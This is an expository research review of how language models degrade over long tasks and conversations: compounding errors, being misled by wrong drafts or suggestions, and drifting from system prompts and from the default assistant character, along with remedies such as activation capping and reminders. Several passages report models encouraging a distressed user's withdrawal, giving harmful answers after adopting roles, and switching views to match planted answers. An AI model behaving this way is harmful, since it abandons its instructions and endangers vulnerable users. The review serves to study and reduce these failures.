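The longer a task is, the more chances a model has to make a mistake, so a flawless result becomes less likely even if no mistake affects any other. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, whatever happened before. Its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, even though it is as likely to get step 100 right as step 1.

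In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) give a formula for this case. If $p$ is the accuracy at each step, the chance of a flawless run falls to $s$ after

$$H_s(p) = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. At 99% accuracy, the chance falls to one half after 69 steps. At 99.9%, it takes 693 steps, so a tenth of the error rate allows a task ten times as long.

Mistakes could also cause further mistakes. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps until its first mistake and on 5% of steps afterwards. Its chance of a flawless 100 steps is 37%, the same as with a constant 1% error rate, because the rate rises only after a mistake. But accuracy at step 100, averaged over all runs, is 96.5% instead of 99%, and the expected number of mistakes is about 2.5 instead of 1. An experiment that only counts flawless runs would miss this effect.

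### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues looked for the effect in a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. The model receives a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. On each turn the user names one word, and the model adds its number to a running total and replies with only the new total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31, "doubt" is −64 and "cable" is −32, the correct replies are 88, 57, −7 and −39. The main tests used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion.

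A reply counted as correct if the model added correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Otherwise one mistake would have made every later reply count as wrong. Accuracy by this measure still fell as the conversation went on.

The cause could have been the growing length of the input or the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, the team replaced the earlier replies with made-up totals in the same format and varied the share that were wrong. With an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, which suggests that length had some effect, though turn 1 is also the easiest because the total starts at zero and the model only has to look up a number. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong totals rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

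The scoring rule penalizes a model for correcting a wrong total, because the model loses the mark for that turn. This probably explains little of the result. To work out the true total at turn 100 from the start, a model would have to add about a hundred numbers at once. Without written reasoning, even the largest models in the study failed when they had to add more than six.

Larger models stayed accurate over more turns. With a correct history, three models of over 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3) were almost perfect at turn 100. But their accuracy also dropped as the share of wrong totals in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues conclude that increasing model size doesn't prevent self-conditioning and may make it worse, perhaps because larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern the context contains. The comparison between sizes is a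 little unfair, though, because a small model that is often wrong has less accuracy to lose.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang et al., 2023) had already described false statements that lead to more false statements. The running-total task adds a controlled comparison in which only the correctness of the earlier replies changes.

This effect is harder to show in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read another team's notes on agents' failed runs and looked for cases where the agent kept building on an earlier mistake. They estimate that this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% in a simulated online shop and 48% in simulated household tasks. These estimates are judgements about failed runs, with no comparison runs, so the agents might have failed in the same way with a history free of mistakes.

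### Reasoning before answering

The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same no matter how many of the earlier totals were wrong, even when all of them were.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, may weaken its tendency to produce the most likely continuation. They compare self-conditioning to an older problem called exposure bias. Researchers proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy for that problem because it trains a model to recover from its own errors. The second possible reason is that the program deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasoned afresh on each turn.

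The models didn't refer back to the earlier totals in their reasoning. All the words were still in the user's messages, so the models may have added everything up again. If they did, they avoided the wrong totals without having to resist their influence, and the result may not apply to tasks where a model has to use its earlier work.

Gemma 3 models that wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked them to were still less accurate after a history with more errors. But this test kept their earlier reasoning in the context, because the models stopped reasoning without it. The comparison therefore can't show whether Qwen3 was protected by its training to reason or by the deletion of its earlier reasoning.

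Asking models to check their previous total didn't solve the problem either. Gemma 3 improved at first but used up its context window sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

### Wrong drafts of harder problems

Reasoning gave much less protection in *Contextual Drag*, by Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026). They tested 11 reasoning models on up to eight sets of problems in maths, science, general knowledge, code and puzzles. They kept only questions that strong open models had sometimes answered correctly and sometimes not, then used those models' wrong solutions as drafts. The prompt told the model to check the draft step by step, judge whether it was correct and write a correct solution. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-32B:

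| Problems | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 65.0 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| HMMT 2024 (competition maths) | 39.1 | 35.6 | 40.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 57.6 | 34.2 | 23.3 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 70.6 | 40.5 | 22.0 |
| CRUXEval-I (code) | 75.8 | 54.9 | 50.9 |
| Game of 24 (number puzzle) | 78.5 | 43.4 | 25.5 |

The exception, HMMT 2024, had only 16 questions. The losses would probably be smaller on the full sets, which include many questions the models nearly always get right.

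Stronger models lost much less. Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-5 only on the four sets of competition maths, where its average fell from 86.0% to 83.1% with one wrong draft. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, fell from 50.7% to 17.5% on the same sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro also lost only a few points, although half of the scores for them in the paper are identical, which may be a copying error.

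Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, to measure how closely the models followed the drafts. They represented each solution as a tree of operations and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions that models wrote after seeing a draft were closer to it than solutions they wrote without one. This distance measures influence and not error, because a solution close to a wrong draft can still be right. With 1, 2, 3 and 4, for example, a wrong draft might be (1 + 2) × 3 × 4, which makes 36. Changing one multiplication to an addition gives (1 + 2 + 3) × 4, which is correct.

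In these tests, the draft was part of the user's message and often came from a different model. Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20B revise its own answer repeatedly, using its last answer as the new draft each time, and its accuracy gradually declined. Accuracy rose when the model instead answered each question from scratch several times and a program took the most common answer.

### When the model knows the draft is wrong

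If the models had simply failed to notice the errors, a warning should have fixed the problem. Cheng and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a prompt that stated several times that the draft's final answer was incorrect. They also went back to the original test and picked out the attempts in which the model had itself judged the draft to be wrong. The table gives simple averages over the four sets of competition maths, calculated from their results:

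| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Wrong draft with a warning | Attempts that rejected the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-32B | 76% | 62% | 71% | 81% |
| Nemotron-7B | 62% | 49% | 55% | 71% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% | 31% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% | 44% | 50% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% | 19% | 31% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 27% | 33% | 45% |

The warning helped four of the models, but all six still did worse than with no draft. It barely helped GPT-OSS-20B and made GPT-OSS-120B much less accurate.

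The last column shows that five of the six models did about as well as they had without a draft, or better, once they had rejected it. On maths, much of the damage in those models therefore seems to come from attempts that failed to reject the draft. This is less discouraging than the paper's conclusion that a model's own correct judgement doesn't remove the effect. GPT-OSS-20B is the clear exception, scoring 31% after rejecting the draft compared with 51% without one, though it recovered fully on the Game of 24.

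But the last column makes the models look better than they are. A model is more likely to spot a mistake in a problem it can solve, so these attempts would have had a higher success rate anyway, which could hide a real loss in accuracy. The test with a warning includes every attempt, so it is better evidence that a draft can mislead a model even when the model has been warned about the mistake.

On MMLU-Redux, five of the six models scored higher with a wrong draft and a warning than with no draft at all. Qwen3-32B, for example, rose from 70.6% to 80.5%. The questions are multiple choice, so a warning that one answer is wrong leaves fewer to choose from, and the gain in accuracy doesn't rule out some harm from the draft.

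### The same wrong answer again

A wrong answer can make later mistakes more likely even when it comes without a full solution. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted wrong answers on their own. In one version, the user asks a question, the assistant gives a wrong answer and the user asks the same question again, up to ten times. In the other, the user asks once and adds "I think the correct answer is", followed by a wrong answer. The user never says that an answer is wrong.

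They tested three commercial models on 43 problems about shapes, and smaller open models on six sets of multiple-choice questions about science, reasoning and social situations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the six sets for the open models:

| Model | No mistake | Two wrong replies by the assistant | One wrong suggestion by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6 | 79.3 | 68.6 |
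| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1 | 55.4 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.0 | 44.5 | 28.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.2 | 21.8 | 21.2 |

Nam and colleagues report that the commercial models lost 37% of their original scores when the mistakes were the assistant's and 39% when they were the user's. The average losses were 20 and 22 percentage points, respectively.

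One wrong suggestion by the user did more harm than two wrong replies by the assistant for Sonnet 4.6 and both Qwen models. But the speaker is not the only difference between the two conditions. The user makes the suggestion in the message the model is answering and claims it is correct, whereas the assistant's wrong replies are one or more turns back.

More repetition usually did more harm. Gemma-2-2B's average fell to 24.2% after one wrong reply and 15.7% after five. Qwen3-4B's fell to 58.8% and 49.3%.

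The models also tended to repeat the particular mistake they had seen. On GPQA Diamond, the researchers chose the planted answer at random from the three wrong options. If that answer had no influence, a third of a model's wrong answers would match it by chance. After ten wrong replies, 75% to 99% of the wrong answers matched it, depending on the model.

Planted mistakes could mislead a model even on questions it normally answered correctly. For each problem, Nam and colleagues compared the model's accuracy with and without the planted mistakes. For GPT-4.1 on the shape problems, the correlation between the two was only 0.13 after two wrong replies, so after those replies the model did little better on problems it normally solved than on the rest. For small open models on GPQA Diamond, the correlations after ten wrong replies ranged from −0.01 to 0.41.

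They conclude that initial competence gives little protection, but their results for the two strongest models contradict this. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were much more likely to stay correct on problems that had been easy for them. When the mistakes were the assistant's, the correlations were 0.52 for Sonnet and 0.73 for Gemini. When the mistakes were the user's, they were 0.74 and 0.70.

### Training with planted mistakes

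Nam and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train three small models to answer correctly despite a planted mistake. They added wrong assistant replies or wrong user suggestions to the training questions and rewarded each correct answer. A comparison group received the same training without the mistakes. In tests with planted mistakes, the average scores of the models trained with mistakes were 43% higher than the comparison group's when the assistant had made the mistake, and 60% higher when the user had.

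Some of the gains carried over to new subjects. After training on science questions, Gemma-2-2B scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond with three planted wrong replies, compared with 4.0% after ordinary training. Before training, it scored only 13.6% even with no planted wrong replies, so it must also have improved in other ways.

The 60% figure depends partly on one failure in the comparison group. After ordinary training, Qwen2.5-3B answered only 14.4% of the science questions correctly when the user suggested a wrong answer, down from 71.6% before training. Without that model's scores on the three logical reasoning tests, the overall gain falls to 46%. Qwen3-4B didn't gain on those three tests, though it improved by about 20 points on the social reasoning tests.

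Training helped less with mistakes the models made themselves. When each model had three attempts at GPQA Diamond and saw its earlier answers, Gemma-2-2B reached 34.9% after training with mistakes and 26.8% after ordinary training. The other two models gained only one percentage point each. Nam and colleagues point out that a planted mistake can mislead a model on a question it could answer. A model's own mistake often means it can't solve the problem, and learning to ignore old answers doesn't teach it how.

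### Why did reasoning help in one test and not the other?

A hundred turns of wrong totals did not affect Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on, but reading one wrong draft cut their accuracy by a third or more on several sets of problems. The tasks differ in several ways that could explain the contrast.

The running-total task requires a new answer at each turn, so a wrong total from turn 40 does not answer turn 90, and the model can work out the correct total from the user's messages. A wrong draft contains a method and a finished answer to the same question the model has to solve, and finding the flaw may take as much skill as solving the problem. The prompt with the draft also included an instruction to study it, while the running-total task did not require the model to look back at more than the last total.

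The amount of wrong text doesn't seem to be decisive. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, lost 27 points on the shape problems after just two bare wrong answers. However, Nam and colleagues limited its reasoning to 2,048 tokens, which may have been too few for some problems.

A mistake probably matters more if it concerns the current problem. To test this, researchers could give the same reasoning model wrong answers either to the current problem or to other problems of the same kind and difficulty. If only the first condition reduced accuracy, reasoning would protect the model from earlier mistakes on other problems but not from a wrong answer to the current one.

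### What could the model be inferring from its mistakes?

Text with many mistakes usually comes from a careless writer, who will probably make more, so a model trained to predict text may make more mistakes after a history full of errors. Sinha and colleagues describe their result as a drift towards "a personality that makes errors". The running-total task is the best evidence for this idea because each turn needs a new number, so copying an old total can't explain most of the new mistakes.

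The results also fit a narrower explanation, in which the model learns from the wrong totals, which don't follow from the dictionary, that the dictionary matters less. The errors would then affect this task but not others. Researchers could test this by planting mistakes about geography, for example, and then asking for sums. If the sums got worse, that would suggest the model had inferred something general about the writer.

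The model may instead have learned that speakers tend to stick to their answers. Nam and colleagues tested this with 56 controversial claims, such as whether employers should be allowed to track their staff. Without any earlier answer, the models departed from their usual view less than 5% of the time. After two planted assistant replies with the opposite view, Sonnet 4.6 switched 39.5% of the time, compared with 24.6% when the user expressed that view. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 22.9% and 9.0%. Carelessness is a poor explanation for these switches because the claims have no correct answer. But the assistant's view appeared twice and the user's only once, which may explain part of the gap. The attention heads that copy earlier text could also produce some of the repetition.

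A model that has a full solution in its context may use it as a starting point. This would explain why, in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, correct drafts generally raised scores while wrong ones lowered them. It would also explain why models' solutions to the Game of 24 resembled the draft even after a warning that it was wrong. The prompt had allowed models to reuse sound ideas from the draft, but the resemblance remained when the researchers removed that permission.

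Nam and colleagues saw the same tendency in code that was meant to be correct. Sonnet 4.6 normally solved one programming problem by building a table of results. After seeing a solution in which a function calls itself, it switched to that method. The example, as printed in the paper, calls the function by the wrong name, and Sonnet 4.6 corrected the name but kept the method.

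## Why do the assistant's character and its hold on instructions change in long chats?

An assistant's manner can change over a conversation even if it makes no factual mistakes. It may stop following its system prompt, for example by slipping into English when instructed to reply only in French. It may also leave its default character, the helpful and rather impersonal assistant it learned to be in training, as when it begins as a cautious adviser and ends as a devoted friend. These changes may have different causes.

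### Two chatbots in conversation

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that ran Turn Surgery, made an early and careful measurement of instruction drift in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B different system prompts and had them talk for eight rounds, one as the user and the other as the assistant, with each sending one message per round. Afterwards, the team went back to each round, replaced the user's message with a probe question and had the assistant answer it. The original conversation stayed the same, so the probes could not affect later rounds.

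The team wrote 100 system prompts covering languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice answers and facts to remember. A short program scored each answer, so the results don't depend on another model's judgement. For example, if the system prompt was "Always reply in French", the probe question was what to do in London as a tourist, and a language detector scored the answer from 0 to 1.

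In 200 conversations between two copies of a model, each given a random system prompt, the copy acting as the assistant followed its own prompt less and less as the conversation went on. It also began to follow the other copy's prompt, which it had never received. For instance, an assistant talking to a very cheerful user could start to sound cheerful itself. GPT-3.5 followed its instructions better than LLaMA2, but its score still dropped by 10%.

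Li and colleagues suspected that the model was attending less to the system prompt. In one attention head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B, they measured the share of attention that went to the system prompt's tokens in 12 conversations. This share fell sharply from one of the assistant's turns to the next but stayed nearly flat while the model wrote a reply. Dilution by a longer context alone would instead make the share fall with every token the model wrote. For example, if the head spread its attention evenly, a 100-token system prompt would get 20% of the attention in a 500-token context and 10% in a 1,000-token one.

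They offer a geometric explanation, in which the model's own words resemble text already in the context while the user's words introduce something new. The proof leaves out parts of the network and treats the user's words as random. It also guarantees the full effect only after about 33,000 user tokens, eight times as many as LLaMA2 can hold. The evidence for the flat stretches within turns is therefore stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

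### Turning up the system prompt

The team's remedy, split-softmax, gives the system prompt more attention. If the prompt's tokens have a combined share $\pi$ of a head's attention, the program replaces that share with

$$\pi' = \pi^k, \qquad 0 \le k \le 1$$

and scales down the other weights so that they still add up to one. With $k = 0.5$, a system prompt with 4% of the attention would get 20%, and every other token would keep 83% of its weight. A smaller $k$ makes the change stronger.

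Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with two alternatives on 20 pairs of system prompts. One inserts the system prompt again before the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference. All three made the model less accurate on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and stronger settings reduced accuracy further. For the same loss of accuracy, split-softmax generally kept the model to its instructions at least as well as the alternatives. But in a round-by-round comparison at one level of accuracy loss, split-softmax did better early in the conversation and repeating the prompt did better later. Repetition also works without access to the model's internals, though it uses space in the context.

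The success of split-softmax shows that attention to the system prompt can affect how well a model follows it. It doesn't show that falling attention caused the drift, because increasing attention to the prompt could help whatever the cause was. The team claims only that the drift and the fall in attention occurred together.

Later work confirms that current models still drift. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them by the student. After every four turns, four models rated 18 symptoms from the latest messages, giving a total score between 0 and 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Some of this decline may be natural, since a student who has already described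 a distracting lesson has less to add. But reminders slowed the decline, so the models could have shown more of the symptoms than they did without them.

There is weaker evidence that drift happens because the model pays less attention to the system prompt. Wan and colleagues also saw attention to the system prompt fall in their study of agents, but they didn't test whether the fall caused drift. Leins and colleagues say their results are compatible with this explanation, but they didn't measure attention.

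### The Assistant Axis

A model can also lose its default character when there is no system prompt to forget. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for that character inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in every role. For each role, they averaged the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes for each token inside the network. They did the same for answers the model gave as itself. The axis is the difference between the default average and the average over all the roles that the model fully adopted:

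$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

A reply's position is the component of its average activation along $v$. The higher the position, the more the model is behaving in its usual character.

The team tested whether the axis affects behaviour by shifting the models' activations in both directions along it. When the system prompt told Qwen to be an economist, it normally still said it was a language model developed by Alibaba. When the team pushed it away from the default, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Pushing Llama and Gemma much further made them write mystical, theatrical prose.

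Lu and colleagues then had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed within the normal range for an assistant when they helped with coding or writing. They moved much further away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three tested models, whichever model played the user.

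The model shifted furthest from its default when users made emotional confessions, demanded that it describe its inner experience, pressed it to reflect on its own workings, or asked it to write in a particular author's voice. It stayed near its default during technical questions, editing, how-to questions and well-defined tasks.

The team also used embeddings of about 15,000 user messages to predict the model's position in its next reply. The embeddings explained 53–77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position.

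These figures don't fully support that conclusion. A message about grief usually comes in a conversation that was already emotional, so it can predict the model's position partly because it reflects the earlier turns. The low figure for movement doesn't settle the question either, because the position will hardly change between two equally emotional messages, whether the model is responding only to the latest message or tending to stay where it was. A better test would predict the position from the latest message and the previous position together.

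One case study supports the idea that the latest messages can undo a shift. A user first told Qwen to act as an information broker for insider trading, and Qwen moved far from its default. After the user asked several ordinary questions about investing, it returned to the normal range. In half of the runs, it then refused to explain how to get a fake passport, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

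Harmful replies are more likely when a model is further from its default character, but leaving that character isn't always harmful. In another test, the team assigned Qwen a role on the first turn and asked a harmful question on the second. The further the first reply was from the default, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 across the models tested. The role also mattered, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the default but the demon gave more harmful answers.

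### Limiting movement along the axis

Activation capping keeps a model from moving too far from its default. If $h$ is the activation at one token, $v$ has length one and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed, the program changes $h$ to

$$h + v\,\max(\tau - h \cdot v,\; 0)$$

With a lower limit of 5, an activation at position 3 moves up to 5, and one at position 7 stays at 7. Lu and colleagues found that they had to apply the limit in several layers at once, 8 of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80.

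On prompts that assigned the model a role likely to comply with harmful requests, this cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60%. The models did about as well as before on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. However, the team chose the layers and the limit by comparing results on these same tests, so the trade-off would probably be a little worse on new ones. None of the tests covered fiction or harmless role-play, where keeping a model close to its default seems most likely to do damage.

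The evidence for long chats consists of a few replayed conversations. In one, a simulated user became attached to Llama, withdrew from other people and began to talk about leaving the world behind. Llama's replies encouraged this. When the team replayed the same user messages with the cap on, Llama's replies identified signs of serious distress and suggested contact with others.

All three models are open, and none reasoned before answering, so the results may not hold for the reasoning models that many people now use.

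### Personal questions in the middle of coding

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, studied much longer conversations and found drift in coding, where Lu and colleagues had found stability. They collected 57 real sessions with the programming assistants Claude Code and Codex CLI. At chosen points, they copied the context, added a question such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" to the copy, and recorded the answer, leaving the original session unchanged. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length, divided into the same turns.

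Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 to 3. A 3 meant a typical assistant's answer ("I don't have personal preferences"), and a 0 meant a personal claim without such a disclaimer ("Python — for the same reason it dominates ML research"). The drift gap is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session. Of 23 models, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30 on five questions about coding. Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.83, GPT-5 had 0.28 and Llama 3.3 70B had −0.03.

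A model can have a small gap without having kept the usual manner. Opus 4.1, which Ding and colleagues treat as a puzzling exception among the Claude models, had a gap of −0.05. It scored only 0.88 even after filler, so it was already giving personal answers and had little room to drift.

The kind of question made a large difference. These are average gaps for six models that drifted:

| Subject of the question | Example | Gap |
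|---|---|---|
| Relationship with the user | "Are we friends?" | 0.63 |
| The model as a programmer | "Do you ever get tired of helping with bugs?" | 0.61 |
| Tastes | "What's your favorite book?" | 0.42 |
| Experience | "What did you do yesterday?" | 0.40 |
| Identity | "Who are you?" | 0.09 |

The models mostly still gave the right answer about what they were, but they became more willing to talk about themselves as if they had tastes and a history.

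The drift also affected some practical requests. When asked for one command with no introduction or formatting, Sonnet 4.6 typically wrote about seven times as much text after the main session as after filler. Requests for an exact output, such as a single word or a fixed piece of data, showed no such effect.

The size of the measured drift depends on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge gave Claude Sonnet 5 an average gap of 0.17, but the averages from five judges ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, so Sonnet 5 may not have drifted at all by this measure. The differences between models are more reliable, since all the judges found larger gaps for Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than for Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. In September 2026, the team added newer models and found a gap of 1.20 for Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6 Astra, though only the main judge scored these.

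### Compaction did not reset the drift

Compaction replaces the old replies with a summary, but on average it did little to restore the original manner. Ding and colleagues compared the gaps before and after 169 compactions and found an average change of only −0.03. In the four Claude models they followed through the main session, individual gaps rose about as often as they fell.

However, the researchers could have missed a brief reset. In the main session, they took each "after" measurement 100 steps after the compaction, where a step is one message by the user or the assistant. At the start of that session, Haiku 4.5 had developed a clear gap after only 5 steps, and Sonnet 4.6 after 25. The new messages could therefore have brought the drift back before the researchers measured it.

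The particular history also mattered little, since the models shifted about as much when the team shuffled a session or used one from unrelated work. A summary of the same kind of work might therefore keep the drift going, even without the original replies.

### Is the assistant stable when it codes?

Ding and colleagues point to length as the main difference between the two studies, since Lu and colleagues stopped at 15 turns and the coding sessions ran to thousands of steps. But several models drifted within the first 25 steps, so length can't be the whole explanation. Whether drift keeps growing after step 25 is a separate question.

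What the user asked probably matters more. Lu and colleagues measured the model's position while it was helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask personal questions, which resemble the messages that caused the largest shifts in Lu's study. The questions alone can't explain the gap, because the models received the same ones after filler. The change seems to require both a real working session and a personal question.

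The two studies also count different things as drift. The judge marks a model down for naming Python as its favourite language, but the model may still be much closer to a helpful assistant than to a ghost or a bard. Lu and colleagues would count it as stable unless its activations moved outside the normal range.

Llama 3.3 70B was stable in coding in both studies, but the results for Qwen 3 32B conflict. Lu and colleagues found it stable, while Ding and colleagues found an average gap of 0.47 and a positive gap in all 57 sessions.

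Ding and colleagues used both measures on Qwen. After a coding session, they pushed its activations back towards the default. Its position on the axis recovered, but the judge scored its answers slightly lower than before, which suggests that the judge and the axis measure different things. The test is limited because the team adjusted only one layer, at four strengths, and activation capping had worked only across several layers.

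### When and how to remind a model of its role

If recent text has pulled a model away from its role, restating the role should help. Leins and colleagues tested this with their simulated students in 1,200 conversations. Some students received a two-sentence reminder to follow the system prompt, and others received their full description again. The program gave these reminders either three times on a fixed schedule or whenever the symptom score had moved at least 4.3 points from its first value. In another condition, a separate model received the scores for each symptom and wrote a specific correction.

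Average scores started between 26.2 and 27.5. The last column shows how much each reminder slowed the decline after the eighth turn, when the first reminders could take effect:

| Reminder | Timing | Final score | Slower decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 7.6 | |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | After drift | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description | Fixed | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description | After drift | 12.9 | 38% |
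| Specific correction | After drift | 18.9 | 87% |

Waiting for drift before giving a reminder had no clear advantage over giving reminders on a fixed schedule. It didn't reduce the number of reminders either, because the scores drifted so quickly that most of these conversations received at least as many as those on the fixed schedule. The full description did somewhat better than the short reminder.

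The specific corrections look far better, but the comparison favours them because the same four judges supplied both the scores that the corrections aimed to improve and the scores that measured success. For example, a correction could tell the student to lose track of the conversation, and the judges would then count that behaviour. The result shows that a model can follow precise directions late in a conversation. It is less clear whether its portrayal of the student also became more convincing.

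Reminders worked even better in the coding study. Ding and colleagues inserted a short exchange that told the model it was an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences and gave an example of a brief answer. Sonnet 5's average score rose from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3. Stating the instruction twice, without the example, raised it to 2.99. But the reminder practically supplied the answers to questions about the model's favourite things, so these scores mainly show that the model followed an instruction it had just received.

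Part of the improvement was unrelated to the role, since exchanges with the same structure about unit conversions, headings or lists also raised the score, to between 1.90 and 2.16. On requests for strict output formats, such as a table with exact columns, an exchange about unit conversions helped about as much as the one about the role (89% correct versus 90%, compared with 82% with neither exchange).

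The effects of the reminders also lasted for different lengths of time. In the coding study, Sonnet 5 still answered like a typical assistant about 100 messages after a single reminder. In the student study, the effect faded quickly. When no reminder came between two ratings, the score dropped by about 5 points on average, though this figure includes the steep fall at the start. A likely reason for the difference is that Leins and colleagues removed each reminder after one reply, while Ding and colleagues left theirs in the context along with the assistant's agreement to it.

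### Three possible causes

The success of reminders fits the idea that the system prompt loses influence as other text accumulates. Four Claude models also followed a recent exchange about their role better than similar content in the system prompt, which fits the same idea, although the exchange also contained an example. But this idea doesn't explain why LLaMA2 picked up the other chatbot's instruction. It also can't explain the drift that Lu and colleagues found, because their models had no system prompt in those conversations.

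The model could be imitating its own earlier replies, as it does with repeated phrases and refusals. Sonnet 4.6's results in the coding session fit this explanation. Its gap was 0.04 after one step and after five, then 0.68 after 25, when the context contained many assistant replies. Sonnet 4.5, however, had a gap of 0.68 after a single step, before a series of replies could build up. The comparison of 23 models can't show whether a model's own replies cause the change. The replies in that session came from Claude, so most of the models were reading another model's words. The real sessions also differed from the filler in the user's messages and the tool results.

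The user's subject and tone are the best-supported explanation for changes in the assistant's default character. The same models stayed close to that character in coding chats and moved away from it in therapy-like chats, and ordinary questions could bring Qwen back to it. The student study fits this explanation, since the friend's later messages did nothing to bring up the student's symptoms.

The user and the model also influence each other. A warm reply can lead a user to confide more, and the user's next message then invites an even warmer reply. Lu and colleagues came close to separating the effect of the user's messages from that of the model's own replies. They replayed conversations with the user's messages fixed and the model's activations capped, but they kept the cap on through the last reply. If the cap were removed just before that reply, the uncapped model would be responding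 to the same user messages but calmer earlier replies. Any difference from the original last reply would show how much the earlier replies had mattered.

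## Does drift keep growing, or does it level off?

An assistant that has drifted a little after ten turns may drift much further over the next hundred, or it may stay about where it is. Let $D$ measure how far its behaviour has moved from the original, starting at zero. If every turn adds 0.3, then $D_{\text{next}} = D + 0.3$ and drift grows without limit. If each turn adds 0.3 but also removes 30% of the drift already there, then $D_{\text{next}} = 0.7D + 0.3$. In that case drift levels off at 1, where each turn removes as much as it adds:

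| Turn | Steady growth | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 2.40 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 6.00 | 1.00 |

### The case for levelling off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that real conversations behave like the last column. They measured drift by comparing the tested model's token probabilities, $q_t$, with those of a reference model, $p_t$, given the same conversation:

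$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y)\,\ln\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

The sum runs over the possible next tokens $y$. This quantity, called the KL divergence, is zero if the two models assign the same probability to every token, and it rises when the tested model assigns high probability to tokens that have low probability under the reference model. The reference model was GPT-4.1, which also received the user's original goal.

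They describe the change from one turn to the next as

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

where $g_t$ is the systematic change, $\eta_t$ is random variation and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a reminder. With $g(D) = 0.3 - 0.3D$ and the other two terms at zero, this is the levelling example above. The function $g$ then acts as a restoring force, because it turns negative when $D$ is above 1.

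The team tested two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2 7B. In one task, the model rewrote a passage over eight turns. It had to use exactly three bullet points, an academic tone and 100–200 words, while the user made conflicting requests such as "Add a personal anecdote". In the other task, the model played a customer with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard. Divergence fluctuated in both tasks but didn't climb steadily. In the writing task, its running average settled near 17.5 for the smaller Llama and 15.0 for the larger one. In the customer task, the models averaged between 5.8 and 6.9.

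### Is there a restoring force?

Dongre and colleagues tested for a restoring force by fitting a straight line to the changes in divergence, $D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$. A negative slope $b$ means that high divergence tends to be followed by a fall. The slope was negative in all six fits, which covered three models with and without reminders.

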